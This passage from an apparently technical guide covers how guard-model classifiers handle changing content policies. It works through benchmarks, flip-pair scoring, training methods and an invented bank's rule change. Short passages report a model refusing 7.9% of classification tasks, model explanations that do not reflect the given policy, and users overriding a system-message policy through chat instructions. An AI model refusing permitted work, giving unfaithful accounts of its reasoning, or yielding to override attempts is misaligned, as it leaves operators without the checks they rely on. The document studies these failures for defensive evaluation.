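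DynaGuard does respond to the policy in some way. When Li and colleagues deleted the whole list of rules, all three models called almost everything safe, and their F1 scores fell below 6%. DynaGuard may treat the presence of rules as a sign that something is probably wrong, then judge the conversation by its general appearance. Alternatively, some of the remaining rules may also have covered the conversation, in which case "unsafe" was the right answer and the label was wrong.

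The flip rate is easy to misread because a model that always answers "safe" would score 100% if every violation counted. Li and colleagues don't say whether they counted only the violations that a model caught under the full policy, but their other figures suggest they did. Qwen3-4B's F1 under the full policy was 26.9%, and the published scores imply that it already called at least 70% of the violations safe. If the flip rate included those violations, it would mean that removing the rule made the model answer "safe" less often, which is hard to believe. A builder who repeats this test should count only caught violations and report how many there were.

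The comparison also doesn't show that specialised training damaged DynaGuard. Qwen3-4B has half as many parameters as DynaGuard-8B, so it can't be the model DynaGuard-8B was made from. Liu and colleagues had matched pairs, so their evidence on this point is stronger.

### Shuffling the rules

The order of the rules shouldn't affect the verdict unless the policy gives earlier rules priority. Li and colleagues tested this on GuardSet-X, a collection of texts, each tied to a single rule. They ran each model with the rules in original, reversed and random order.

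| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, changed order | Items with the same verdict in every order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 72.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 77.3% | 77.7% | 89.1% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.7% | 67.1% | 65.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 74.2% | 86.7% |

DynaGuard lost 7.4 points, more than any other model, and dropped from first place to second. GuardReasoner, a guard model that writes out its reasoning, gained 6.4 points, although a third of its verdicts depended on the order. Average accuracy can therefore stay the same or improve while many verdicts change. The large standard deviations of the consistency rates, which the paper cites as a sign of instability, add no information beyond the averages, because any yes-or-no result with an average of 86.7% has a standard deviation of about 34 points.

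Shuffling the rules takes the least work of the four tests. It does not change the correct verdict, so a builder can measure consistency on ordinary unlabelled traffic. The bank would probably add its rule on security checks at the end of the policy, so it should test whether the model applies the rule as reliably there as at the top. Passing is weak evidence that a model follows the policy, because a model that ignores the policy would also give the same verdict in every order.

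Li and colleagues also tested models on DynaBench, a test set averaging 13.8 rules per item, after shuffling the rules for half of the items and removing the violated rules from 30% of the unsafe ones. The accuracy of DynaGuard-4B, a smaller version, fell from 71.8% to 59.5%. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 56.9% to 63.1%, most likely because it called most items safe anyway and the edits made more of them safe. Accuracy alone can therefore improve even when a model doesn't follow the changed rules any better.

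### Judging policy-flip pairs

Policy-flip pairs avoid this problem if the model gets credit only when it is right under both policies. The table shows how two useless models would score on each test.

| Test | Model that always answers "unsafe" | Model that always answers "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on an unseen policy, with half the items in violation | 0.67 | 0 |
| "Safe" verdicts after removal of the violated rule, counting all violations | 0% | 100% |
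| Same verdict in every rule order | 100% | 100% |
| Flip pairs with both verdicts right | 0% | 0% |

If 500 of 1,000 items should be blocked and the model blocks all 1,000, its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1. Its F1 is then 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1), or 0.67, as in the first row. It still gets every flip pair wrong, because it blocks the side of each pair that it should allow.

In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduced PolicyShiftBench, the largest test of this kind described here, for guard models that judge images. Each prompt contains seven policies, one for each risk category, and the model should block the image if any policy prohibits it. The test has 2,000 items made from 265 images, so each image appears under seven or eight combinations of policies. All but three images should be allowed under some combinations and blocked under others.

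The verdict on a selfie depends on which privacy policy applies. The policy for social media allows recognisable faces and car number plates but blocks identity documents. The policy for street-level maps blocks all three, so it forbids the selfie.

The Policy Shift Score (PSS) measures how often a model follows such changes. Song and colleagues calculate it as follows:

1. They group the items that share an image $x$ and a risk category $c$.
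2. Within each group, they list every pair of items whose correct verdicts differ. These are the flip pairs.
3. A flip pair counts as right only if the model's verdicts on both items are right.
4. The score of a group, $s_{x,c}$, is the share of its flip pairs that the model got right.
5. The PSS is the average over the set $\mathcal{G}$ of groups with at least one flip pair:

$$\text{PSS} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{(x,c)\in\mathcal{G}} s_{x,c}$$

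The same formula works for text. Suppose the bank judges one question under four policies, where A and B allow it and C and D forbid it. The flip pairs are AC, AD, BC and BD. A model that is wrong only under B gets AC and AD right, so the group scores 0.5, although three of the four verdicts were correct. If a second question has a single flip pair and the model gets it right, that group scores 1, and the PSS is the mean of the two scores, 0.75. Pooling all five pairs would give 0.6, because the question with more policies would count for more.

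The next table gives averages over the benchmark's two halves, with all scores out of 100. The first two rows are calculated for comparison.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | PSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always blocks | 50 | 67 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 52.2 | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 62.1 | 49.4 | 27.4 |
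| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2 | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| People | 89.0 | 90.1 | not reported |

Random guessing would get a quarter of the flip pairs right, since both verdicts in a pair must be correct. Llama Guard 4 got 1.6%, so it must have given nearly every image the same verdict under both policies. GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a guard model for images, had a slightly higher F1 than GPT-5.4 but got 3.2% of the flip pairs right, compared with GPT-5.4's 45.5%. A builder choosing between them by F1 would pick the model that hardly responds to the policy. On one half of the benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored almost exactly as a model that always blocks would, with an accuracy of 50.0, an F1 of 65.9 and a PSS of 2.0.

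People judged 88% of the items correctly on one half of the benchmark and 90% on the other. If their errors were spread evenly over the flip pairs, they would get both sides of a pair right at least 78% of the time, because an 11% error rate on each side means at most 22% of pairs contain an error. By that estimate, even Gemini 3 Flash scored more than 25 points below people. Newer models may have narrowed the gap.

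Reasoning first also helped on images, raising Qwen3.5-35B's score from 18.6 to 29.8, but it increased the time per item from about 0.1 seconds to 13 seconds. As noted earlier, reasoning can also make strict thresholds much less useful.

Some of the policies reverse ordinary expectations. One, for a page where customers upload identity documents, blocks every image that doesn't contain an identity document or bank card, even a harmless holiday photo. A bank that verifies customers online might well have such a rule. This policy is the only one on privacy in the benchmark's held-out half, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right on 4.7% of the privacy items there. It apparently classified images by whether they were harmful instead of applying the policy.

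### Changing the image as well as the policy

A model can fail a flip pair because it ignores the policy or because it overlooks the detail that decides the verdict. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) created SafeEditBench, a benchmark that varies both the policy and the detail. They used an image editor to change only the offending part of unsafe images, for example by turning a weapon into a camera, which gave them about 60 pairs of nearly identical images. Human annotators then labelled the images under five policies. The share labelled unsafe ranges from 0% under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest, which forbids even a kiss.

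Song and colleagues ran several existing models on this benchmark. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model, had a macro-F1 (an average of separate F1 scores) of 48.7. All six specialised guard models scored lower, from 45.6 for Piao and colleagues' model to 27.5 for Google's ShieldGemma 2, with Llama Guard 4 at 30.1. This agrees with the financial text results, where the general models usually beat the guards. The human labels make the agreement more convincing, though 60 pairs of images is a small sample for ranking models.

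The two extreme policies are deliberately odd, and few organisations would adopt them. They are good for checking whether a model uses the policy it is given, because the common-sense answer is wrong under them. They are less useful for predicting how well a model will handle an ordinary revision, such as the bank's narrower rule on advice.

### Exceptions, conditions and invented terms

Real policies contain rules that modify other rules. The bank forbids financial advice but permits comparisons among its own products, so a guard model must apply the exception before giving a verdict. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 text conversations, each paired with three policies of increasing difficulty. The model must list exactly the rules that the chatbot violated, usually five to seven.

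The first level has about 16 independent rules per policy. The second adds exceptions and conditions, for about 29 rules in all. The third has about 33 rules and replaces familiar concepts with fictional ones defined in the policy, so the model can't rely on what it learned about privacy or fraud. The table gives the share of conversations for which each model listed exactly the right rules.

| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented concepts |
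|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, whole policy | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

These percentages are lower than the models' accuracy on single rules because one error among 16 or more rules makes the whole answer wrong. A model that judged each rule correctly 96% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 16 right in about 52% of conversations. The paper's count of wrong and missing rules implies that GPT-5.5 misjudged roughly 4% of the rules at both of the first two levels, so its fall from 54.0% to 35.3% may come mostly from the longer list. The implied error rate rose to between 6% and 9% at the third level, where the invented concepts made individual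 rules harder.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard handled exceptions poorly. Its error rate per rule rose from 6–8% at the first level to at least 11% at the second. It did much better when it judged one rule at a time, because the test then supplied each rule with the relevant parts of the policy. The bank could do the same by storing each rule with its exceptions, but a policy with 29 rules would then need 29 calls per conversation instead of one.

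Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a claim the chatbot had quoted or denied as one it endorsed. Models also wrongly applied exceptions when they matched one phrase but missed the context that ruled the exception out. At the bank, a model might see "your savings accounts" in a question that also asks about a competitor's account, and apply the exception for the bank's own products. Extra reasoning made little difference with independent rules but raised GPT-5.5's score for near-complete lists by 5.5 points at the second level and 14.5 at the third.

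The scores exclude the 7.9% of cases that GPT-5.5 refused to judge. At the bank, a refusal would count as invalid output and block the request.

### How far to trust these results

Language models wrote most of SafePyramid's material. Grok 4.1 wrote the conversations, while GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each wrote the policies for one level, so differences between levels may partly reflect differences between these three models. Three models voted on each label. Human experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels in a sample, and the team removed the cases the experts disputed. But even if only 1% of the rule labels were wrong, about a quarter of the conversations at the second level would contain at least one wrong label, and a perfect judge couldn't match all the labels in those conversations. The benchmark also has no score for careful human readers.

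To label each image in PolicyShiftBench, three models answer factual questions about it, such as whether it shows a recognisable face, and a program applies the policy to the majority answers. All three models agreed on 97.5% of the answers. Using a program makes the labels consistent and easy to audit, but it limits the test to policies that a program can apply, such as "Block the image if it shows an identity card". This excludes rules like the bank's rule against unsuitable advice, which two employees might apply differently. Models could do better or worse on such rules than on the ones in the benchmark.

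Most of these researchers had an interest in the results. Liu and colleagues, Li and colleagues, Song and colleagues, and Piao and colleagues each trained a guard model and compared it with existing ones on tests they had designed or chosen. Li and colleagues report that their model beat DynaGuard-8B by 15 points on GuardSet-X, but they had trained it on other examples from that collection. On the altered DynaBench, where both models had trained on the original data, their model led by 0.4 points. The scores of models that the researchers did not train are more credible, though researchers have little reason to search for the prompt that best suits a rival. SafePyramid has less of this problem because it introduces no new guard model, and ByteDance's own model came fifth of ten.

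Image results apply only partly to text. A low PSS on images includes errors from failing to see a number plate or read small print. Those errors don't arise with text, so Llama Guard 4's score of 1.6 is not an estimate of how it would handle the bank's requests. But the text results show the same kind of failure. DynaGuard often kept its verdict after the violated rule was removed, and guard models missed many violations of financial rules they had been given. The removal result comes from only one specialised guard model, though, and nobody has yet run these four tests on the bank's policy.

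### A flip test for the bank

The bank has made four changes to its policy, and it can test each one separately:

1. Staff write 100 requests whose verdict the change should reverse. Two people label each request under both versions of the policy, and the bank drops requests on which they disagree or clarifies the rule.
2. Staff write another set of requests on the same subject whose verdict should stay the same. "What is the rate on your five-year loan?" is allowed before and after the ban on comparisons with competitors.
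3. The guard model judges every request under both versions, with the rules in several orders.
4. Staff sort the results by the pair of verdicts, not just by whether each verdict was right.

For the ban on comparisons with competitors' prices, which turns allowed requests into forbidden ones, the results might look like this:

| Verdict under the old policy | Verdict under the new policy | Requests | Likely explanation |
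|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Forbidden | 70 | The model followed both versions |
| Allowed | Allowed | 22 | The new rule had no effect |
| Forbidden | Forbidden | 6 | The model blocks the subject under any policy |
| Forbidden | Allowed | 2 | The model misread the rule |

The model gave the right verdict in 168 of 200 cases (84%) but followed the rule change for only 70 of the 100 requests. A test under the new policy alone would have shown 76 correct verdicts, including six that the model would have given without the change. The 95% confidence interval for the share of flips is about 60% to 78%, so 100 requests are enough to show that the rule isn't working yet.

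The bank should report results for each change separately because a model that blocks too much will tend to fail when the bank narrows or removes a rule, while one that blocks too little will tend to fail when the bank widens or adds one. For the new rule on security checks, the old policy is the new one without that rule, so the flip test is also a removal test.

The 22 requests that the model allowed both times deserve the closest reading. If most of them mention a competitor without naming a price, the rule may be poorly worded, and adding an example to the policy might fix it. The bank would then need new requests for the next test, because a rule rewritten to handle these 22 will probably work better on them than on real customer requests.

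## Choosing how to put new rules into force

The bank can put a new rule into force by changing the classifier's training data, its settings or the policy text in its prompt. It can also have a model extract facts from each request and a program apply the rule to those facts. The table compares these methods and gives a rough estimate of how long each takes for a single rule.

| Route | Time until the rule applies | What it needs | Running cost | Typical failure |
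|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel and retrain | Weeks | Hundreds or thousands of new labels | Low | The old rule stays in force until training is finished |
| Generate training data from the policy | Days | A clear policy, a language model and staff to check samples | Low | Generated requests differ from real ones |
| Switch a category or move a threshold | Minutes | A category that matches the rule | Low | Most new rules match no category |
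| Give the policy to a reasoning model | A day or two | A clear policy and test requests | High | The model misapplies exceptions |
| Give the policy to a small model trained to read policies | A day or two, once the model exists | The same, plus earlier training on many policies | Low to moderate | The model falls back on the rules it was trained on |
| Extract facts and apply explicit rules | Hours, or days if the rule needs a new fact | A list of facts and a way to extract them | Moderate | A wrong or missing fact |

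### New labels from people or from the policy

To retrain a fixed-label classifier, staff collect requests that the new rule affects, label them, and correct old labels that the rule has made wrong. This work is slow, but a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform a reasoning model such as gpt-oss-safeguard.

A language model can supply much of this data. For Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, a language model generates training examples of each kind of content that a written "constitution" lists as allowed or forbidden. When the constitution changes, the developers generate new examples instead of waiting for users to send them.

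*SingGuard* (2026), on a family of guard models from Ant Group, describes a similar process in more detail:

1. The team takes keywords from each category in the policy.
2. A model without working safety training writes harmful requests and answers on those subjects. A normal model writes harmless requests, refusals and safe answers.
3. The team has each example labelled again independently and keeps it only if the new label matches the intended one.
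4. The team translates examples into other languages and checks them again, because translation can weaken a harmful request until it no longer breaks the rule.

The checks reduce errors but don't remove them. When several models labelled existing public data for the same project, they agreed with human safety labels a little over 90% of the time. At that rate, a bank that generated 1,000 examples could have almost 100 wrong labels. An error would pass every check if the writing model and the checking models misapplied the policy in the same way, so staff should read a sample themselves.

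### Switches and thresholds

OpenGuardrails, Wang and Li's guard model, lets its operator switch categories and adjust thresholds almost immediately and without new data. YuFeng-XGuard offers similar control.

However, the operator can only choose among distinctions that the model already makes. If the bank wants to forbid advice on moving money abroad, the closest category is specialised advice. Switching it on would also block comparisons of the bank's own savings accounts, which the bank has decided to permit. Lowering the threshold would block more borderline advice of every kind. Switches are most useful when a rule covers a whole category, or as a stopgap when too much blocking for a few days is better than too little.

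### Giving the policy to a reasoning model

With gpt-oss-safeguard, the operator changes the policy text and the model applies the new version to the next request. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test of this ability. The model received several policies at once, and an item counted as correct only if the model was right under all of them. The table also gives F1 scores on two ordinary moderation tests.

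| Model | Right under every policy | OpenAI's 2022 moderation test | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss 120B, the general model | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss 20B, the general model | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

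As in SafePyramid, one mistake makes the whole item wrong. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used. If there were ten and the errors were independent, the larger model would be right about 92.6% of the time on each policy, and the general model it came from about 89.4%. The 14-point gap would then be about three points per policy, similar to the gaps on the other two tests.

OpenAI made these measurements itself, partly on its own policies. In SafePyramid, the independent test described earlier, gpt-oss-safeguard handled exceptions poorly unless it checked one rule at a time.

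How the bank writes the policy therefore matters. In its user guide, OpenAI says the model can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens, but 400 to 600 worked better in early tests. It reports a small but meaningful loss of accuracy with each added policy and suggests shortening each one to 300 to 600 tokens. It also advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", which make it unclear when a rule applies. Operators can run a draft policy on old content before launch to find definitions that are too broad.

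The model's explanations help staff find mistakes, but they don't prove that it followed the policy. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can include invented content and may not reflect the policy the model received.

A customer can also try to override the policy with instructions in the message. OpenAI tested this in chat, where users tried to make the model say a phrase that its system message prohibited. The 20B safeguard model resisted 51% of these attempts, and its general counterpart resisted 64%. At 120B, the safeguard model resisted 73% and the general model 78%. OpenAI doesn't recommend the safeguard models for chat, and a classifier limited to a fixed output format may behave differently, but the bank should still include such messages in its tests.

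Running the model on every request is also expensive. OpenAI filters content with small classifiers first. It also sometimes lets the user continue while its internal model finishes the check, and intervenes if the model finds a problem. This could work for a chat answer, which the bank can correct a few seconds later, but it would be risky for a transfer unless the bank holds the payment until the check is done.

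### Teaching a small model to read the policy

Small guard models are cheaper to run, but many keep applying the rules they learned in training. Several research teams have tried to prevent this by changing the policy from one training example to the next, so that memorised rules no longer give the right answer. After this one-time training, the operator changes rules by editing the prompt.

Liu and colleagues call their method Augmented Policy Training. They started with 24,096 labelled prompts from Aegis 2.0 and added one copy of each with an altered policy:

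1. If the prompt is unsafe, they delete between one and five categories at random but keep at least one that the prompt violates. They renumber the remaining categories, so a question about injecting drugs might change from category S5 to S3.
2. If the prompt is safe, Claude 3.7 Sonnet looks for the category it comes closest to violating and edits the guidelines so that it does. A request for rude names becomes a violation once the harassment rule forbids lists of insults.
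3. If no category comes close, Claude writes a new one. A question about whether people may eat any animal becomes a violation of a new rule on the treatment of animals.
4. If the prompt would be harmless under almost any policy, it stays safe, and they only delete random categories.

Claude edited an existing category for 2,964 prompts and added a new one for 4,788. The next table shows how each change affected a one-billion-parameter Llama model on FinancialRisk, the financial policy missing from its training data.

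| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts and policy | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Every example included twice | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Copies with the categories in a different order | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Copies with deleted categories | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Copies with edited guidelines | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Copies with deletions and edits | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

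Repeating the data didn't help, so the improvement came from the altered policies. Edits alone made the model flag far too much, probably because every edited policy came with the answer "unsafe". Deletions add altered policies for which the right answer is still "safe". Using both also raised the F1 for naming the violated financial category from 0.02 to 0.39.

The method did much less for Gemma 2 2B. On FinancialRisk, it mostly restored the F1 lost in ordinary training, reaching 0.80 compared with 0.81 before any safety training. Although these scores are similar, the model's errors changed considerably. For every 1,000 violations in the test, the model missed 280 and wrongly flagged about 54 harmless items before safety training, while the final model missed 190 and wrongly flagged about 200. On Do-Not-Answer, another test with some unfamiliar categories, Gemma's recall fell from 0.74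 before safety training to 0.64 with ordinary training and 0.57 with the new method.

The researchers also used 800 other FinancialRisk items while developing their models, though they left the financial policy out of the training data. The method might therefore do somewhat worse on a policy that they had never tested.

Another limitation is that the edits only turn safe prompts into unsafe ones. Liu and colleagues chose this because an unsafe prompt may violate several rules, and a model would have to edit all of them correctly to make the prompt safe. As a result, the unsafe share of the training examples rose from 51% to 67%. The edits teach the model what to do when the bank adds or widens a rule, but not when it removes or narrows one. If the bank expects both kinds of change, it should add examples in which an edit makes a forbidden request acceptable, and have people check them.

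PolicyShiftGuard, an image guard model by Song and colleagues, learns from policy changes in both directions. The first of its two training stages uses 3,000 examples in which the order of the policies, their labels and their positions vary at random, so the model can't rely on a rule always appearing in the same place. The second stage uses 1,908 flip pairs, each with one image, a policy that blocks it and a policy that allows it.

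Ordinary training would treat the two halves of a pair as separate examples. Song and colleagues add a margin loss that compares them directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = \max\left(0,\; m - \left[s(q^+) - s(q^-)\right]\right)$$

Here $s$ is the model's score for "unsafe", $q^+$ is the image with the policy that blocks it, $q^-$ is the same image with the policy that allows it, and $m$ is the gap the researchers want between the two scores. Suppose $m$ is 1. If the model scores a photograph of a knife at 2.0 under the blocking policy and 1.8 under the allowing one, the gap is 0.2 and the loss is 0.8. The loss is zero once the gap reaches 1. To reduce the loss, the model has to make its score depend on the policy, because giving every knife a higher score would raise both scores.

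The table gives the Policy Shift Score (PSS) for the version with seven billion parameters. PSS, defined in the previous section, measures correctly judged flip pairs.

| Stage of training | Policies used in training | Held-out policies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.5 | 0.0 | 4.8 |
| After training with randomised policies | 83.1 | 57.5 | 70.3 |
| After training on flip pairs | 73.8 | 70.4 | 72.1 |

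The flip pairs raised the average by less than two points. They mainly improved results on held-out policies while worsening them on familiar ones, which is a good trade-off for an organisation that often rewrites its rules. Randomising the policies had an unexpected drawback. Ordinary fine-tuning without it had already reached about 67 on held-out policies, so the full method gained only about three points there. The margin loss was essential to the second stage. Training on the same pairs without it gave an average F1 of 59.2, compared with 76.9 for the full method and 72.9 for the first stage alone.

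The final model took 0.16 seconds per image, while Gemini 3 Flash took about six seconds. Its average PSS was well above Gemini's 50.6. But Gemini judged 78.3% of individual items correctly under held-out policies, compared with 69.9% for the final model, so an operator who cares most about total errors might prefer Gemini. Song and colleagues trained and tested PolicyShiftGuard only on images. The bank could build similar pairs from customer messages, as long as it kept them separate from the requests in its flip test.

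*SingGuard* applies the same idea to text as well as images, on a much larger scale. The team widened rules, narrowed them, added exceptions and changed their priority, then relabelled the same content under each version. They also showed the model full policies, parts of policies, single rules and reworded rules. In its slow mode, the model marks each rule in turn as violated, not violated or not applicable. The model's accuracy under changing policies was 74.2%, compared with 64.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model.

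Such checks take time, and LPG, a guard model by Li and colleagues, shortens them. Its developers trained it on about 40,000 examples, each with a different list of rules. Instead of writing out its reasoning, it runs ten internal steps that produce no text, then outputs a verdict and the numbers of the violated rules. On the altered DynaBench test, a version without the internal steps was right 68.1% of the time, and the version with ten steps was right 72.2% of the time. A version that wrote out its reasoning was right about 73.1% of the time but took almost five times as long. On PolicyGuardBench, which it was not trained on, LPG had an F1 of 77.9, less than a point above that of DynaGuard's smaller version and well below GPT-4o's 87.8.

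### Extracting facts and applying explicit rules

A model can also answer factual questions about a request, and an ordinary program can then use the answers to reach a verdict. Song and colleagues labeled their images this way. One of their violence rules blocks an image if it shows real graphic violence, unless it is a news or historical record or shows a combat sport. To adapt the rule for another platform, they only had to change its conditions, because the facts about the image stayed the same.

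The program always checks every exception, and staff can see exactly which fact led to a verdict. Its main weakness is that the facts it relies on may be wrong. Song and colleagues recorded 53 facts for each image, so even the low rate of disagreement mentioned earlier means that the models disagree on more than one fact per image on average, although many of these disagreements wouldn't affect the verdict. All three models can also agree on a fact and be wrong.

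Song and colleagues' procedure treats an unresolved fact as absent. The program therefore allows the image when the fact is a reason to block it, and may block a harmless image when the fact is an exception. A bank should instead mark unresolved facts as "unknown" and send the request to staff when the decision depends on them.

Explicit rules work best for conditions that people can check with little disagreement, such as the destination of a payment or whether the customer names a competitor. Rules that depend on judgement don't suit this route, because turning one into a question such as "Does the customer ask for advice?" only moves the difficult judgement from applying the rule to establishing the fact.

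### One rule change by two routes

Suppose the invented bank decides to forbid advice on moving money abroad. Its advice rule permits comparisons among its own services, and until now it has treated "What's the cheapest way to send £5,000 to Spain?" as one of these. Of about 60 requests a day that concern sending money abroad, 20 ask for advice. The other 40 are transfer instructions or questions about fees, and both remain allowed.

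To retrain a small classifier, the bank would:

1. Search the last 30 days of messages for the subject, which would yield about 1,800 requests, 600 of them asking for advice.
2. Have two people label each request. At 30 seconds per label, this takes 30 hours.
3. Correct the old training data. If it has 50,000 requests drawn from normal traffic, about 100 ask for this kind of advice and carry the label "allowed".
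4. Train the classifier, choose a threshold and run the flip test.

To use a reasoning model, a policy writer would instead add a rule such as this:

```text
ADVICE-4: MOVING MONEY ABROAD
Advice: a recommendation, comparison or plan for the customer.
Forbidden: advice on whether, when or how to send money abroad.
Allowed: instructions to make a transfer; questions about our fees,
limits and delivery times.
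Examples:
"What's the cheapest way to send £5,000 to Spain?"  -> forbidden
"Should I move my savings to a French account?"     -> forbidden
"Send £200 to my sister in Madrid."                 -> allowed
"What do you charge for a transfer to France?"      -> allowed
```

Suppose the assistant receives 20 forbidden requests a day. Retraining the classifier takes 15 days, and the new classifier misses one request a day. Testing the written rule takes only two days, but the reasoning model that applies it misses four a day. Until the chosen option is ready, the assistant answers all 20. The table shows how many forbidden requests it would answer in total under each option.

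| Days after the decision | Retraining only | Written rule only | Written rule until retraining is finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 315 | 152 | 107 |
| 60 | 345 | 272 | 137 |
| 180 | 465 | 752 | 257 |

With these numbers, the written rule is better for the first 84 days and retraining is better after that. Using the written rule until the classifier is ready is better than either alone. The bank may not want to retrain at all if it expects to change the rule again within a few months, or if very few customers ever ask.

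The reasoning model's verdicts can help staff find examples for retraining, but staff should label the examples themselves. If they copied the verdicts as labels, the new classifier would learn to allow the kinds of request that the reasoning model misses.

The bank must also make sure that these requests reach the reasoning model. A small filter that passes on 300 requests a day would reduce calls to the model by 97%. But if the bank trained the filter on the old harm categories, nothing in its training would lead it to pass on a polite question about sending money to Spain. Adding a list of countries and currencies to the filter would be a crude but quick fix. The bank should run the flip test on the whole system, since testing the reasoning model alone would miss this failure.

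### When the policy is silent or contradicts itself

The new rule covers money sent abroad but not money brought home, so it misses a customer who asks for the best way to bring an inheritance home from Canada. Guard models tend to allow whatever their rules don't cover, and *SingGuard* acknowledges this for its own model. The bank's intent classifier wouldn't catch the request either, because it looks like an ordinary question about transfers.

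Retraining doesn't make up for a missing rule. Each person labelling the requests has to guess what the bank wants, and the classifier learns a mixture of their guesses. The bank can notice this during labelling if it records how often people disagree and reads the requests they labelled differently before training begins.

The rule also conflicts with an older one. If a customer asks which of the bank's own accounts is best for sending money to Spain, the new rule forbids an answer and the exception for the bank's own products permits it. OpenAI advises policy writers to state which rule takes precedence, and which violation counts as the main one when content breaks several. The bank could settle both problems with three more lines:

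```text
ADVICE-4 overrides the exception for our own products.
For advice on money arriving from abroad, return "unknown"
with the reason "rule_unclear".
```

Explicit rules make contradictions easier to find before launch. Suppose the program uses three facts: whether the customer asks for advice, whether money leaves the country, and whether the question concerns only the bank's own products. These give eight combinations of answers, and a program can check them all. It would find that the two rules conflict in one combination, when all three answers are yes. It would miss the question about the inheritance, because none of the three facts covers money arriving from abroad.

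If a policy is written in ordinary language, staff can check two rules for a contradiction by running the same requests with the rules in each order. A verdict that changes with the order may mean the rules contradict each other, but some guard models are sensitive to order even when the rules agree, so staff have to read the rules before changing them.

When the policy doesn't cover a request, staff handle it until the policy owner decides how such requests should be treated. The owner should then add the decision to the policy, with the request as an example, because the guard model will otherwise keep returning "unknown".

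## Updating the classifier and monitoring it in use

Each time the bank writes a rule, adds a purpose or retrains a model, it changes a classifier that it has already tested. The update may work as intended and still damage something else, often the classifier's ability to reject unknown requests. A team that checks only whether the classifier has learned its new labels will miss this damage.

### New labels can damage rejection

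Prajapati and Pushp (2026), in *Does Personalization Break Trust?*, measured this damage for voice assistants that learn a few personal commands after the customer has started using them. They proceeded as follows:

1. They trained DistilBERT, which has 66 million parameters, on the known intents of a public dataset.
2. They measured how well one minus the top probability separated unknown requests from known ones.
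3. They taught the model several new intents from five examples each. They used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them.
4. They measured the separation again.

They repeated this with five random seeds on each of five datasets. CLINC150 has its own out-of-scope requests, and for the other four they held out some intents to serve as unknowns. The last two columns of the table show how far AUROC fell with the top-probability score and with the Mahalanobis distance.

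| Dataset | AUROC before | AUROC after | Drop, top probability | Drop, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 0.964 | 0.886 | 0.078 | 0.004 |
| BANKING77 | 0.873 | 0.806 | 0.067 | 0.027 |
| HWU64 | 0.866 | 0.769 | 0.097 | 0.023 |
| SNIPS | 0.945 | 0.687 | 0.258 | 0.091 |
| MASSIVE | 0.842 | 0.787 | 0.055 | 0.027 |

On CLINC150, the share of pairs in the wrong order rose from 3.6% to 11.4%. Results worsened most on SNIPS, perhaps because it has only seven intents, so adding two changes the classifier a lot. The invented bank has ten purposes, so it is closer to SNIPS than to CLINC150.

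Prajapati and Pushp report that in-scope accuracy held steady, but they measured it only on the newly taught intents. Accuracy on the old intents fell on every dataset, by 8 to 31 points. A team that tested only the new intents would have missed this drop.

On CLINC150, 68% of the unknown requests that the model wrongly accepted went to the new intents, which made up only 3.3% of the labels. This is probably because every example in the update belonged to a new intent, so the training never penalised the model for choosing new intents too often. If the bank taught its assistant about travel insurance this way, the assistant might start to classify questions about overdrafts and mortgages as travel insurance.

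### Why a new threshold doesn't repair the ranking

Choosing a new threshold after an update like this would not change the AUROC, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which the threshold does not affect.

In the earlier AUROC example, three out-of-scope requests score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four in-scope requests score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The AUROC is 9/12, and the bank can catch two of the out-of-scope requests while rejecting only one in-scope request. Suppose an update lowers the 0.6 to 0.15. The AUROC falls to 7/12, and the bank now has to reject two in-scope requests to catch two out-of-scope ones. Changing the threshold can trade one kind of error for the other, but no threshold can catch two out-of-scope requests and still reject only one in-scope request.

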